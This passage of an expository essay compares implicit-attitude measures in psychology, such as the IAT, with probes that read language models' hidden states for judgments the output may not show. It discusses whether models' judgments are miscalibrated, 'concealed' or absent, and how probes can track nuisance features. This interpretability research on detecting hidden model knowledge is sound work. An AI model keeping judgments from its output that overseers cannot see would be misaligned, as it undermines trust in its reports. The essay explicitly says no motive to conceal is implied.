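The direct ratings agreed with the questionnaires no better than the indirect ratings did, even though the direct ratings and the questionnaires are all self-reports. If implicit and explicit measures diverge mainly because they measure different attitudes, the direct ratings should agree well with the questionnaires. Noise doesn't explain the weak agreement, because correcting for the measures' internal consistency raises the correlation between the direct ratings and the Attitudes Toward Blacks Scale only from 0.25 to 0.33. The same correction raises the correlation between the direct and indirect ratings from 0.64 to about 0.91.

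Study 2 varied the similarity of the measures more gradually. Its 48 students did the task with faces and also with group names, such as "African Americans". They also rated how warmly they felt toward each group. When the task used names, indirect ratings correlated at 0.65 with direct ratings of the same names, at 0.48 with the warmth ratings and at 0.38 to 0.46 with the questionnaires. When it used faces, the correlations ranged from 0.48 with direct ratings of the same faces to 0.21 with the Modern Racism Scale. Payne and colleagues had ranked the pairs of measures by similarity in advance, and across ten pairs the ranks correlated at 0.90 with the size of the correlations. All ten correlations come from the same 48 people, which makes the 0.90 less decisive than it looks.

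Matching the formats could also make two measures agree for the wrong reason, such as a habit of using the rating scale in a certain way. Study 3 tested this by adding photos of beer and water. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks, but scores for race and drinks were not reliably correlated with each other, even when the same version of the task produced both. So the shared format didn't create agreement by itself. But the agreement could still come from the particular photos. Both versions use the same 24 faces, so a student who likes several of the White men's faces will score higher on both, regardless of their attitude toward White people in general.

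### Adding social pressure

A more serious objection was that students may have ignored the warning and rated the faces in both versions. Both versions would then have measured an explicit attitude. Payne and colleagues therefore tried to influence only the direct ratings in Study 4. Some of the 71 students read that their opinions were valuable even if they were not "politically correct". The others read that everyone is vulnerable to racial bias and should watch for it.

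Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.71 in the low-pressure group and at 0.31 in the high-pressure group. Pressure made students' direct ratings of Black and White faces more equal, whichever group their indirect ratings favored, so the average direct rating hardly changed. This pattern supports the editing argument, and a difference in format can't explain it, because both groups did the same two tasks. But each group had only about 35 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.84 under low pressure and from −0.02 to 0.58 under high pressure.

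An Italian replication found a smaller difference in the same direction, with correlations of 0.63 under low pressure and 0.40 under high pressure. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2020) then repeated the study with 1,103 students at four American and four Italian universities. Direct and indirect ratings again agreed well, but pressure made no reliable difference in Italy, and in the United States the correlation was higher under high pressure (0.58) than under low pressure (0.47). Most of this reversal came from two of the four American universities, and the other two had effects close to zero.

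Ebersole and colleagues speculate that the instructions may have meant something different in 2016 and 2017 than in 2006, when Payne and colleagues collected their data. Students with more prejudiced attitudes may have resented a lecture about bias and answered more frankly. Egalitarian students may have objected to being told that they needn't be politically correct. However, average attitudes were about the same under both instructions.

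The replication supports the idea that similar formats produce higher correlations, but it also reopens the objection that Study 4 was meant to answer, because without the pressure effect it is harder to show that students couldn't control their indirect ratings. If many students rated the faces both times, the high correlation shows only that people rate the same faces similarly twice. This objection doesn't apply to the low correlation between direct ratings and questionnaires, since neither is an implicit measure. Two honest self-reports about race can disagree when one is about faces and the other is about social policy, so a disagreement between Anna's questionnaire and her IAT doesn't have to come from a hidden attitude.

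### One attitude or two?

Payne and colleagues don't conclude that implicit and explicit attitudes are the same. Their matched versions of the two measures correlated at 0.53 on average, and noise explains only some of the remaining disagreement. In Study 3, correcting for internal consistency raises the correlations to about 0.58 for race and 0.44 for drinks, still well below 1.

The strongest evidence for two attitudes comes from a much larger study by Bar-Anan and Vianello (2018), which analyzed data from 24,015 people, with several kinds of measure and more than one topic. This design lets researchers estimate how much of a score comes from the kind of task, because someone who does well on a task for reasons unrelated to attitudes should do so on every topic. A model with two related attitudes, one implicit and one explicit, fitted the data better than a model with a single attitude.

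This counts against the view that format explains the whole gap, because it means that implicit measures share something that self-reports lack. It is less certain that they share an attitude, because tasks of the same general kind can also share method variance, as Schimmack objected about the two IATs in the adversarial collaboration. With 24,015 people, a model with two attitudes can also fit better even if the attitudes differ only slightly. The findings are compatible, because format can lower the correlation between two measures that also reflect partly different attitudes. But a weak correlation between an IAT and a questionnaire makes the attitudes look more different than they are.

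### Where zero falls

Even if the two measures correlated perfectly, we couldn't be sure that Anna's scores disagree. We say they do because her questionnaire score is at the midpoint and her D score is above zero, but this assumes that the midpoint and zero both mean no preference. Payne and colleagues warn against comparing average scores even between their matched versions. People rating a fairly neutral character will give less extreme ratings than people rating a face, so the same score doesn't mean the same thing in both versions.

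Blanton and Jaccard, in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* (2006), call a scale arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places someone on the underlying dimension, or how large a difference of one point is. They illustrate this with an invented scale for height:

score = (height in feet + 200) × 40

Suppose a scale for height gives a six-foot man a score of 8,240 and a newborn about 8,060. The scale ranks people by height perfectly and would predict anything that height predicts. But someone who saw only the score of 8,240 couldn't tell whether the man was tall, and a score of 0 would mean a height of minus 200 feet.

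Researchers can find the neutral point of a preference scale, the score at which people have no preference, by comparing scores with choices. Suppose people rate two CDs, A and B, from 1 to 7 and then choose one to take home. Each person's score is their rating of A minus their rating of B. If people who score 0 are equally likely to choose either CD, the neutral point is 0. If 70% of them choose A, the group tends to prefer A despite scoring 0, and the neutral point is below 0.

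For the race IAT, the equivalent would be to find the D score at which people are equally likely to favor a Black or a White applicant. If that score were 0.3, Anna's 0.5 would indicate a much weaker preference than it seems to. Blanton and Jaccard give several reasons why the neutral point might not be zero. The good words might be more strongly good than the bad words are bad, or the Black faces might be more typical of their group than the White faces are. These details mattered to the public because the IAT website at the time told 73% of the people who took the race test that they had at least some preference for White people, and 43% that it was strong.

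Greenwald, Nosek and Sriram (2006), in *Consequential Validity of the Implicit Association Test*, replied with data from about 8,500 visitors who took an IAT on George W. Bush and John Kerry. For someone who reported no preference between the candidates, the expected D score was −0.004, close to zero. This is good evidence that the IAT procedure doesn't shift the zero point by itself. It is weaker evidence about the race test, which uses different pictures. The comparison also depends on people reporting their preferences accurately, which is a reasonable assumption for presidential candidates but is the point in dispute for race.

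Using behavior instead avoids that difficulty. *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice*, the 2015 article that put the neutral point of the race test well above zero, reexamined published studies and found that people whose behavior favored neither group tended to have positive IAT scores. The MODE model offers another explanation, that these people may have a negative automatic reaction but override it, in which case their positive scores would be accurate. The defenders' main evidence is still their theory-based analysis of 36 studies, *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory to Validate the Implicit Association Test*.

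Replication Index describes a comparison of several implicit measures in which the race IAT exaggerated White Americans' preference for their own group. Even Jost, who defends the test, largely accepts that there is no clear cutoff between biased and unbiased people. Anna's score of 0.5 is therefore evidence that she prefers White people more strongly than someone who scores 0.1 does, but it is weaker evidence that she has a preference at all.

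### A model that always answered yes

Greenwald and colleagues liken D to d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which describes tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The theory separates how well listeners can tell whether a tone is present from how readily they report one, and d′ measures the first. If a listener reports a tone every time, their answers don't show whether they can't hear the difference or hear it well but report a tone too readily.

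Qwen3-0.6B was in the same position when it answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical arguments. Villuri and colleagues traced the judgment from the hidden states to the answer to find where it was lost. The probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the logit margin had an AUC of 0.89, which shows that most of the information was still present just before the answer.

The final step discarded it because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the cut-off for answering YES. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has 2.4, the model ranks them correctly but answers YES to both. With a cut-off of 2.93, it would answer YES only to the valid one.

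Villuri and colleagues always tested the cut-off on argument structures they hadn't used to choose it. It raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, which is about as much as the margin allows. The margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart (d′ = 1.72), and if both groups follow bell curves, the best cut-off is 81% accurate. The researchers got the same result without labels by putting the cut-off at the median margin, since they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

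Changing the prompt can have the same effect. With four worked examples before each question, the average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margins' order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79, and their AUC barely changed. The examples therefore seem to have moved the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, which a better threshold alone could not have achieved.

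The researchers then tried 120 combinations of model, question wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy depended mainly on how far the average margin was from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. A model could therefore score well under one wording and poorly under another even though its underlying judgment was roughly the same. Arbitrary labels could reverse the ranking itself. When a model with 4 billion parameters had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one option order. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, as if it had swapped the letters, and changing the threshold could not correct that.

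None of this requires the model to have learned to hide its judgments. Before it was trained to be an assistant, Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered YES nearly every time. This doesn't fit the argument from training, in which the problem arises when developers reward answers that people like. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost no such offset before or after assistant training.

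### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing a probe with the margin has the same advantage as comparing the two versions of the affect misattribution procedure, because both scores concern the same question in the same prompt. Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might reveal nothing.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What could recover the judgment |
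|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing: no judgment to recover |

"Concealed" means that the hidden states contain a judgment that the model's final step doesn't use, and it implies no motive. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing more, so the hidden states could still contain a judgment in a more complicated form.

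A single model can have more than one of these problems. Miscalibration accounted for most of the gap between Qwen3-0.6B's useless answers and the probe, but the probe still did better than the margin. In larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared.

| Measurement | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
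| Accuracy in a forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's freely written answers were worse than its forced choices mainly because some replies contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing those replies with the probe would have shown a sizable gap, but choosing between the YES and NO logits closed most of it. The remaining gap of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero. A small advantage can still matter for difficult cases. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe was right 63% of the time.

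Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to every question in the maze task. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little information to recover. For paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70. Moving the threshold would help little on these shorter paths, because the margin ranks the answers poorly.

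### What the probe picks up from the text

A probe can also outperform a model's answer without detecting any judgment about whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and then tried to predict which ones were correct. Probes seemed to do well, but so did a simple formula based on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, when other models judged correctness strictly, the formula had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the hidden states. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many of the errors from the text alone.

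The way researchers label answers can create a similar illusion. Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one, so the labels depended partly on wording. A probe that detected the wording could appear to detect correctness, even on new kinds of problems. The same could happen with a moral probe if its labels came from a search for words such as "betrayed".

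The yes-or-no task avoids much of this because every answer looks alike, but the conclusions still contain clues. A probe had an AUC of 0.82 when the model was given only the conclusion, compared with 0.96 when it was also given the premises. Many invalid conclusions apparently sounded implausible. The researchers therefore looked at invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, which are hard to recognize as invalid without the premises. On these, the probe had an AUC of 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, which is much better evidence that the model had computed something about the argument.

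The study's limits matter for moral questions. It covers only artificial problems in English with exact answers, and only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Orgad, Gekhman and their colleagues found larger gaps in factual recall, so the small gap in logic doesn't mean that gaps are small everywhere. Still, the study shows that a probe should beat the best use of the model's own output, with the threshold corrected, before anyone calls the probe's advantage hidden knowledge.

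### Realigning the answer inside the model

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report larger gaps and a different remedy. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state just enough for the second probe's scores to match the first's, and the later layers continue from the altered state. If the first probe favors option B and the second favors C, the change pushes the model toward B.

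These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when KAPPA altered six layers:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| BBQ-Age, on stereotypes about age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

On several tests of academic knowledge, such as school science, the probe was at most a fraction of a point more accurate than the model. The gap was therefore largest on questions that tend to elicit a popular or stereotyped answer. KAPPA helped Qwen2.5 7B less, raising its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 58.8% to 64.1%, although the model's probe was 80.1% accurate.

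Park and colleagues argue that KAPPA does more than raise or lower the logits of particular answer symbols. The directions it changes lie 65 to 70 degrees from the ones that set those logits. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, where the options are numbered 1 to 4, also increased agreement between model and probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, where the options are lettered A to C. This suggests that the method affects something more general than a bias toward the letter A. But accuracy changed little in freely written answers, rising from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and falling from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

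A badly placed threshold could still account for part of the gap. In the two sets of BBQ questions, about half don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so it could have learned how often "undetermined" was correct, which nobody had told the model. Adding a constant to that option's score might have recovered some of the same accuracy. The angle shows that KAPPA works differently from this correction, but the correction might still have worked. To find out how much of the gap is concealment, researchers would need to compare the probe with output scores adjusted using the same training questions.

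### Setting the threshold for a moral verdict

Villuri and colleagues could correct the threshold because they had labels or knew that half the conclusions were valid. Nobody knows what share of the acts in a set of moral stories is wrong, and people disagree about individual cases, so it is difficult to say where the threshold for "yes, that was wrong" should be.

The mother who read her son's messages in the earlier example had a margin of 1.3 in favor of "Yes". If the model's margins average 3 over a wide range of stories, the model may rank her act among the less serious ones, even though a forced choice would produce "Yes" for nearly every story. The probe's zero is also an unreliable neutral point, because it depends on the mix of training examples. If researchers used four "wrong" examples for every acceptable one, instead of equal numbers, logistic regression would typically add about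 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) to every score. The mother's probe score of 1.5 would then have been about 0.1 with a balanced set.

Researchers can avoid some of this by comparing rankings. For example, they could check whether the probe and the margin both rank the mother's act as worse than reading a stranger's postcard and less bad than selling her son's diary. If both put it in the same place among several hundred stories, the probe's "wrong" and the model's "it depends" may reflect the same judgment with different cut-offs.

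## Does the score show an attitude of one's own or knowledge of what others think?

Even if a probe and the logit margin agree on how the mother's act ranks among other stories, both could reflect what most people would say about it. The same doubt applies to Anna's D score. All her life she has seen and heard films, news reports and jokes that link Black people with bad things. Even if she thinks these links are false, knowing them might be enough to make her respond faster when White faces share a key with good words.

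### Apples and candy bars

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, argued that IAT scores may reflect what people know of others' views rather than their own attitudes. They gave 85 students an IAT on apples and candy bars and asked about half of them to rate both foods as well. Every student then chose either an apple or a small Snickers bar. On the IAT, more than 90% associated apples with good words more strongly than they did candy bars, but slightly fewer than half took the apple. The ratings predicted which food students chose, but the IAT scores did not.

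Karpinski and Hilton's explanation was that people hear almost nothing bad about apples, while candy bars are known both for tasting good and for rotting teeth. In their view, the IAT measures the associations a person has encountered in their environment. A high score on the race test would then show that someone lives in a culture that devalues Black people, but not that they personally do.

To test this, they tried to change the environment. Fifty students took an IAT on young and old people, read 200 word pairs for what they thought was a memory experiment, and took the IAT again. Half of them always saw "elderly" with words such as "cheer" and "youth" with words such as "filth", and the other half saw the opposite. The preference for youth shrank among students who had seen "elderly" paired with good words and stayed the same in the other group. Self-reports did not differ between the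 groups.

This is weaker evidence than the snack experiment. The difference between the groups was statistically significant under one way of scoring the IAT and narrowly missed significance under two others. The students rated young and old people only at the end, so a change in their self-reports would have gone undetected. The word pairs may also have slightly changed the students' own evaluations, in which case the IAT correctly measured a change in their attitudes.

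Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock developed this objection in a 2004 article whose title asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the IAT. Jackson had spoken of the pain of hearing footsteps on the street, thinking of robbery and feeling relieved to see a White person. Arkes and Tetlock argued that such reactions can come from knowing a stereotype, without any hostility, and that an attitude is something a person endorses at some level. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No place for nostalgia in science*, replied that endorsement is a feature of explicit attitudes, and that implicit prejudice can't be dismissed as mere association.

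Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "prejudice", and experiments can't settle that part. But researchers can test whether IAT scores depend more on people's own evaluations or on their knowledge of what other people think.

### A test with different labels

*Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test* (Olson and Fazio, 2004) gives the example of someone with a severe peanut allergy. This person may gag at the sight of a peanut, but they also know that most people like peanuts. When "peanut" and "pleasant" share a response key, that knowledge could help them sort faster and make them look fonder of peanuts than they are. Olson and Fazio call such associations "extrapersonal" because they are in the person's memory but don't affect their own evaluation.

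They thought that the standard IAT encourages people to use their knowledge of what others think. Its labels, "Pleasant" and "Unpleasant", suggest a general standard, and so does the red X that appears after a mistake. Their personalized version has the labels "I like" and "I don't like" and no red X. In two of their four experiments, they also replaced words like "freedom" and "murder" with ones that people disagree about, such as "coffee" and "football".

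Students who took both versions of the race test had an average D score of 0.48 on the standard version and 0.36 on the personalized one. In an experiment on apples and candy bars, the standard test correlated with self-reports at 0.09 and the personalized test at 0.69. In another on George W. Bush and Al Gore, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.81. These two experiments had only 59 and 47 participants, and the difference between the correlations for the politicians was no longer reliable when Olson and Fazio used a version of the D score.

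We'd expect a higher correlation with self-reports if the new labels remove contamination from cultural knowledge. But the correlation could also be higher because the labels turn the test into a self-report. When a Black face appears and one of the keys is labeled "I like", Anna may consider whether she likes the face instead of sorting it by race, and no red X will appear to correct her. In studies with 15,667 participants, Nosek and Hansen found that people rated the faces and other targets more often in the personalized version, and that this seemed to explain its higher correlations with self-reports.

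Olson and Fazio's students sorted Black and White names about equally accurately in both versions of the test, so most of them can't have been rating the names on every trial. But thinking about whether they liked a name could still have changed how fast they sorted it. *Detecting Attitude Change with the Implicit Association Test* reports two experiments in which the personalized version seemed to detect changes in people's attitudes better, but a test that prompts people to rate things would probably have that advantage too.

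### Asking people what others think

A more direct approach is to ask people about their culture's attitudes. Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us* (2008), asked participants how warmly they felt toward two groups and how warmly they thought American society felt toward those groups. The seven studies, with 107,709 participants or sessions, also covered foods, politicians and many other topics. If the IAT measures cultural knowledge, people who think society strongly prefers White people should score higher on the race test, whatever their own feelings.

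| Topic | IAT and own attitude | IAT and perceived culture | Perceived culture, allowing for own attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White Americans | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| George W. Bush and John Kerry | 0.63 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Candy bars and apples | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Median of 95 topics | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Perceived culture was noticeably related to IAT scores only for the politicians, and that relation disappeared once Nosek and Hansen took people's own attitudes into account. Bush's and Kerry's supporters probably overestimated how many others liked their own candidate. The questions about culture had some validity, since people who thought that society favored White Americans also expected employers to favor them (a correlation of 0.51). The candy bar result also undermines the original objection, because IAT scores correlated with self-reports among 371 participants.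 Karpinski and Hilton had not found that correlation with 40.

This is strong evidence that the IAT doesn't measure what people believe others think. But Karpinski and Hilton's theory was about the associations people have been exposed to, and people may be poor judges of their own exposure. Nosek and Hansen accept this distinction and suggest that cultural experience may shape implicit attitudes in ways people can't report, even though cultural knowledge adds nothing.

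Correlations also can't detect an influence that is the same for everyone. Suppose growing up in the United States adds 0.3 to every American's score on the race test. An American with no preference of their own would then score 0.3, only 0.2 below Anna's 0.5, but every correlation in the table would stay the same. Nosek and Hansen reply that culture isn't a constant, because people's impressions of society's racial preferences varied even more than their own preferences did. But people can disagree about their culture and still have absorbed much the same associations from it.

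### When an association counts as one's own

The two explanations predict different scores for people who evaluate something differently from those around them. Nosek and Hansen tried to test one such group, people with peanut and shellfish allergies, but could recruit only 14, too few for a separate analysis in the article.

In 2006, Fazio's group created a conflict in the laboratory between people's own attitudes and the opinions of others. Participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another was bad, then watched a video in which children preferred the bad one. They thought the children's opinions were silly, but their IAT scores shifted toward those opinions. Their scores on a priming measure and on the personalized IAT did not shift. In *Conceptualizing Personal and Extrapersonal Associations*, Olson, Fazio and Han defend their view that the standard IAT picks up information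 that is not part of a person's attitude.

Nosek and Hansen interpret the experiment differently. People can decide to disregard a silly opinion when answering a question, but they don't store associations in memory as "mine" or "not mine", so the children's opinions could still influence what participants do later. In this view, an association that Anna picked up from films is as much hers as any other if it affects how she sees and treats people.

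The two sides agree more than they seem to. Olson and Fazio define extrapersonal associations as ones that don't come to mind when a person encounters the object, and so don't guide behavior toward it. Nosek and Hansen allow that associations that affect only a test might not count as attitudes. For both, the deciding evidence would be whether participants who had seen the video were more likely to pick up the object the children liked.

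### Models learn everyone's opinions

Anna learned what other people think as a by-product of living among them, but a language model needs this knowledge to predict text. Representing what a particular writer or character would say helps the model continue a sermon, a product review or a villain's speech. Its hidden states should therefore contain many opinions that it doesn't express as its own, and a probe could pick up any of them.

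*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) critiques methods that look for truth without labels, such as the one by Burns and colleagues. The researchers took movie reviews and added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, on whether each review was positive. The methods often recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers added random words to the prompts, the methods could find the difference between those words.

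This can happen because of the loss that Burns and colleagues minimized. A probe that gives 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of 0, and so does one that gives 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one. The method therefore tends to find whichever feature is most prominent.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why texts alone don't reveal what a score measures. Suppose every text reflects two independent quantities, the wrongness of an act (c) and the formality of the writing (z), which follow the same bell curve. Then the mixtures (c + z) ÷ √2 and (c − z) ÷ √2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. Someone with only the texts couldn't tell whether wrongness and formality or the two mixtures had produced them. Real texts are less symmetrical, so the argument doesn't rule out finding the right quantity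 in practice, but it shows that researchers need labels or experiments to know which quantity they have found.

Labels don't completely solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on new statements of the same kind but often failed when the statements contained "not". For example, a probe may have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, so it could classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

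Researchers have since made progress on both problems. Probes trained on both a statement type and its opposite can't use the same shortcuts, as the Llama 2 results for "larger than" and "smaller than" showed, and more capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* partly addresses distractions like the random words. The method groups similar hidden states and adjusts each group separately, so the feature distinguishing the groups no longer dominates. But it isn't meant to separate a model's own knowledge from its representation of what a character knows.

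In the evil-character experiment by Gilg and colleagues, the probe seemed to respond at least partly to the preferences of whichever character the model was playing.

### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

A probe trained on good labels can also mix the property it should measure with another that often accompanies it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls the unwanted property a nuisance and shows with a simple formula that accuracy can't reveal it. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it doesn't, and let N do the same for the nuisance. Compare two scores:

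score A = T

score B = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose the target is wrongness, the nuisance is secrecy and α is 0.4. Four invented stories would get these scores:

| Story | Wrong (T) | Secret (N) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man reads his wife's diary behind her back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| A man insults a waiter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Friends plan a surprise party | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
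| A woman waters her plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores put every wrong act above every acceptable one, so both have an AUC of 1. But only score B would change if the friends planned their party openly. In a borderline case such as the mother's, a probe like score B would lean toward "wrong" just because she acted in secret.

Klein tested how much this happens by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed. For example, an AI model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses. Klein trained many probes on data in which the target and the nuisance went together 90% of the time, then kept those with statistically equivalent accuracy. The table shows how far the edits moved the probes' scores, as a percentage of the average gap between the two target groups.

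| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service in a restaurant review | Good or bad food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative or positive product review | First person ("I", "my") | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative or positive product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 3–12% | 2–11% |

In Qwen, 65 probes for surgeons and nurses were about equally accurate, with AUCs close to 1, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Choosing the most accurate probe wouldn't have helped, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the nuisance variable ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the models and settings.

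The product reviews suggest that the cause is a correlation in the training data. Reviewers refer to themselves in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones, so first-person wording normally doesn't help predict whether a review is negative. Probes still came to rely on it when Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated. When the training data had no such correlation, the net shift nearly disappeared for both kinds of product review and for the biographies. For the restaurant reviews it fell but was still as high as 28% in some Qwen probes, partly because the directions for good service and good food are similar inside the models.

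These results also suggest choosing the probe that does best on cases where the target and the nuisance conflict, such as female surgeons and male nurses, rather than the one with the best overall accuracy. For Qwen, this reduced the average effect of the gender edits from 22% to 13%. When the candidates also included probes from which Klein had removed the gender direction, the effect fell to 3%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

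Klein used two AI judges to check the edits, and they often disagreed. The remedy also works only for nuisances that researchers have thought of and labeled. For a moral probe, possible nuisances include secrecy, violence, strong emotion, religious language and how many people would condemn the act. A probe that ignores one of them may still respond to the others.

### Five checks on a measure

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who uses texts to measure a social concept should report up to five kinds of evidence. They had text embeddings in mind, but the checks apply equally well to a moral probe.

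| Check | What a good moral probe would show |
|---|---|
| Stability | Scores stay about the same with reworded prompts or a nearby layer |
| Agreement | Scores match an independent measure, such as ratings by people who didn't label the training texts |
| Distinctness | Topic, length and style don't account for the scores, and the scores help to predict human verdicts beyond what those features predict |
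| Known groups | Clear wrongs score higher than clearly acceptable acts |
| Outcomes | Scores predict something outside the test, such as what the model later does |

Researchers seldom report the evidence that would show whether a measure is picking up something other than the intended concept. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported how stable their measures were, but none fully showed that its measure was distinct from things like topic and style, and only one properly tested its measure against an outside outcome.

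The distinctness check can be hard to interpret. In the example given for it, a score for gratitude in online comments, the comments' topics accounted for 78% of the score's variance, while length and style accounted for only 2%. The score may mostly measure topic, but the overlap could also come from gratitude itself, because the topics were inferred from the words in the comments, and a word like "thanks" is the obvious sign of gratitude. The score also added some information, raising the AUC for predicting human labels from 0.966 to 0.983. The same difficulty would arise for a moral probe with a word like "betrayed", which describes both what a story is about and what is wrong with it.

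Most of these checks also don't distinguish a model's own judgment from its knowledge of what people think. A probe that measured only how many people would condemn an act could give stable scores that agree with human raters, rank clear wrongs above acceptable acts and are distinct from topic and style. It would fail only the check on outcomes, and only if the model sometimes acted against majority opinion.

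### Detecting a moral subject

Some moral probes measure only whether a sentence raises a moral issue. The six probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* were trained with the labels "moral" and "neutral", not "right" and "wrong". A probe could therefore give the same score to a story about a nurse comforting a patient and a story about a nurse tormenting one.

The study calls this kind of detection "a low bar". Earlier work in the same series found that probes could separate moral from neutral sentences in the first layer of OLMo-2, a small open model, where the model has done little more than read the words. The new study found that models also distinguish one moral concern from another. The six probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they overlapped but were far from identical. Probes for a matched set of nonmoral concepts averaged only 0.013. The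 overlap may be specific to morality, but the study leaves open the possibility that it is a response to emotionally charged content.

The study then examines 300 dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Probes separated the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94% accuracy. Each dilemma direction overlapped with the directions for its two concerns 2.7 times as much as with mismatched pairs, but most of each dilemma direction was specific to the conflict. The study concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment."

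The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. The probes were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, so they could have detected a sign of tension but would not be expected to detect a verdict, even if the hidden states contained one. To look for a verdict, researchers would need pairs of stories that raise the same issue but have different answers. For example, the patient could beg for the painkiller in one version and have refused it in the other. Wu and Shi's stories, which change only a person's motive, are a good model.

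Even a probe that passed this test could be measuring the model's prediction of other people's verdicts. Adapting Nosek and Hansen's approach, researchers could ask a model for its own verdict on each story and, in a separate conversation, for its prediction of what most people would say. They could then check which answer the probe's score matches on stories where the two differ. They could also put the same story in a prompt that asks what a strict religious community would think of it. If the score rises toward "wrong" whenever the model is describing people who would condemn the act, the probe is measuring whichever judgment the model is describing, its own or someone else's.

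## Does changing the hidden score change behaviour?

For Nosek and Hansen, an association that Anna picked up from films is hers if it affects how she treats people. A correlation between implicit scores and behavior doesn't show that the association has this effect. Suppose Anna grew up in a town where nearly everyone was White. That could have made her faster at pairing White faces with good words and less at ease with Black colleagues, without either causing the other. Her D score would then help predict her behavior, but lowering it wouldn't change how she treats anyone. Similarly, the word "secretly" in a prompt could raise a probe's score for "wrong" and make the model more cautious, without the higher score causing the caution.

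Experiments can help to separate these possibilities. Researchers try to change the score in a randomly chosen group and see whether that group then behaves differently from the other participants. If it doesn't, the procedure may have changed an attitude that has no effect on behaviour, as ibuprofen lowers a sick child's temperature without curing the infection. Or it may have changed the test score and left the attitude as it was, as dipping a thermometer in cold water lowers only the reading.

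### Changing people's implicit scores

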